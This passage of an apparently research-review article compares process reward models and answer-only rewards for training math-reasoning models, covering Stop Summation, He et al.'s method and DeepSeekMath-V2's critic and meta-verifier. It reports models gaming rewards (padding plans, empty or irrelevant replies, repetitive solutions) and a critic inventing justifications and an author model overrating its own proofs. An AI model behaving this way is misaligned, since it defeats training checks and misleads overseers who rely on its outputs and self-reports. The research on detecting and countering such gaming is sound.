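Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that much of the exploitation occurs because standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that point on. Suppose a solution has three planning steps that score 0.9 each and a wrong step that scores −0.5. The total is 2.2, and another planning step would raise it to 3.1. In the experiments, models trained with summed rewards learned to plan at length without solving the problem.

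Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get nothing. In the example, the credit is −0.5 no matter how many planning steps the model adds.

One experiment trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. When the step rewards were summed, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Using the minimum step reward instead kept training stable for over 200 steps, and the model reached 49.3%, against 48.3% for training on the answer key. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps as training on the answer key to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

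The minimum delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. Around step 270, the model's accuracy dropped sharply while its PRM reward rose. It had begun to give empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". This happened in every experiment with the PRM as the only reward. The published scores come from the best saved version of each model, and picking that version requires problems with known answers.

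In the example, the minimum rises from −0.5 to 0.9 if the model stops after its planning steps and never attempts the solution. The minimum has this weakness because it depends only on the steps in the chain and can't penalize missing ones. Cheng and colleagues also blame the PRM's left-to-right reading, because the PRM scores a harmless opening sentence before there is any sign of whether a solution will follow.

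They fixed this by rewarding right answers on a tenth of the training problems, about 800 of 8,000. This kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all the improvement for this model came from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so that is nine more right answers. The mixture also improved the two other models in the study, by about three to four points over training on answers alone, and less of that gain came from a single test.

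Models can exploit answer checks too. In a run that combined both rewards and gave the PRM double weight, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check, and the PRM didn't detect the repetition either. Training collapsed within five steps after these solutions first appeared.

Other remedies try to remove the benefit of padding or stopping early. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He et al.) merges neighboring correct steps into one "thought" and rewards it once, so splitting a step or adding safe ones earns nothing extra. The method also reduces the step-level reward on problems that the model rarely solves, so that it can still experiment. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on 1,070 problems gained 6.67 points on AIME 2024, or two of the 30 problems. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes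 a stricter method for code, which rewards the reasoning only if the finished program works. An empty reply then earns nothing, but the correct steps in a failed attempt also go unrewarded, and rewarding those was the main reason for using step-level rewards.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and checks on the critic

Proofs usually have no final answer to compare with a key, so most of these safeguards are unavailable. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for proofs, a second model to check the critic, and an author model that learns from both. The critic lists a proof's faults and scores the whole proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The critic isn't given a reference solution and doesn't have to identify which fault comes first.

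The team collected 17,503 problems from contest archives, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. The critic's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the critic's score and s is the mathematicians' score. Because the reward depended only on the score, the critic could give a bad proof the right score and invent the reasons.

Mathematicians therefore also graded the critic's reviews, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. The team trained a "meta-verifier" on these grades and multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of each review. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the critic's scores. However, the critic had been trained to raise this rating, so some of the improvement may not be real.

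The author model has to write a proof and then review it in the critic's format. Before this training, it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the critic easily found flaws in them. Its reward is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m,

where s is now the critic's score for the proof, s′ is the author model's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-review. A reply in the wrong format gets nothing. With a perfect grade for the self-review, the rewards are:

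| Critic's score | Author model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The author model gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and the highest for fixing it. But the formula rewards agreement with the critic, which is the same as rewarding honesty only if the critic is right. If the critic misses an error and scores the proof 1, an author model that reports the error and scores its own proof 0.5 gets a reward of at most 0.88 instead of 1.

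As the author model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the critic needed new training data, and the team automated the labeling. The critic reviews each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every review that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported fault, the proof gets a score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human ones, and Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. A proof with an error that the critic misses every time would still enter the training data with a score of 1.

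For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each 64 times. It then revised the best ones using reviews that reported faults, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 reviews. This is a demanding test if the reviews are independent. A flaw that one review catches only 10% of the time would get past all 64 about 0.1% of the time. But a false alarm rate of 5% would also reject about 96% of sound proofs, so the method needs a critic that rarely reports faults that aren't there. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the model can't recognize, and here the same model wrote and reviewed the proofs.

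Mathematicians graded the best proofs:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam Competition 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results would have earned gold medals. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant that year scored 90. On problems it couldn't solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own attempts. Because humans graded the entries, these results are much stronger evidence than the paper's comparisons with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which DeepSeek's own critic judged. The contest results don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because no entry came from a system without it.

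### Whether outcome rewards are enough

The case for rewarding only final answers is mainly practical. Checking answers against a key takes little effort and is hard to game, and by Shao and colleagues' account, training on final answers took models from weak results to near-perfect scores on the AIME in about a year. DeepSeek itself had earlier listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts when developing the reasoning model R1. As He and colleagues summarize them, DeepSeek's objections were that steps are hard to define and that PRMs generalize poorly, are exploited by models, and make training less efficient. Liu and colleagues' result for average step scores supports this view.

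The case for step-level rewards is strongest where final answers give little information. On a problem the model never solves, checking only the final answer gives a nearly correct attempt the same score as a hopeless one. Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting with H steps and few correct paths, outcome-only training needs at least about 2<sup>H</sup>/H samples, while rewarding correct openings needs about H. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples versus 20. The gains they measured were much smaller, at under two points, partly because real problems have more than one route to an answer and real PRMs mislocate errors.

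Answer-only rewards may also encourage bad reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that they teach models to guess an answer and check that it fits instead of deriving it, because both methods earn the same reward. The paper presents this as a conjecture that a controlled comparison of training methods would test.

For problems with short answers, the evidence favors keeping the answer key as the main reward and using a PRM, if at all, to locate errors in failed attempts. Proofs need a critic or a formal checker. It is still unclear whether step-level rewards now lead to sounder reasoning, because Liu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues tested their models only on final answers and did not repeat the 2022 count of wrong steps in solutions with correct answers.
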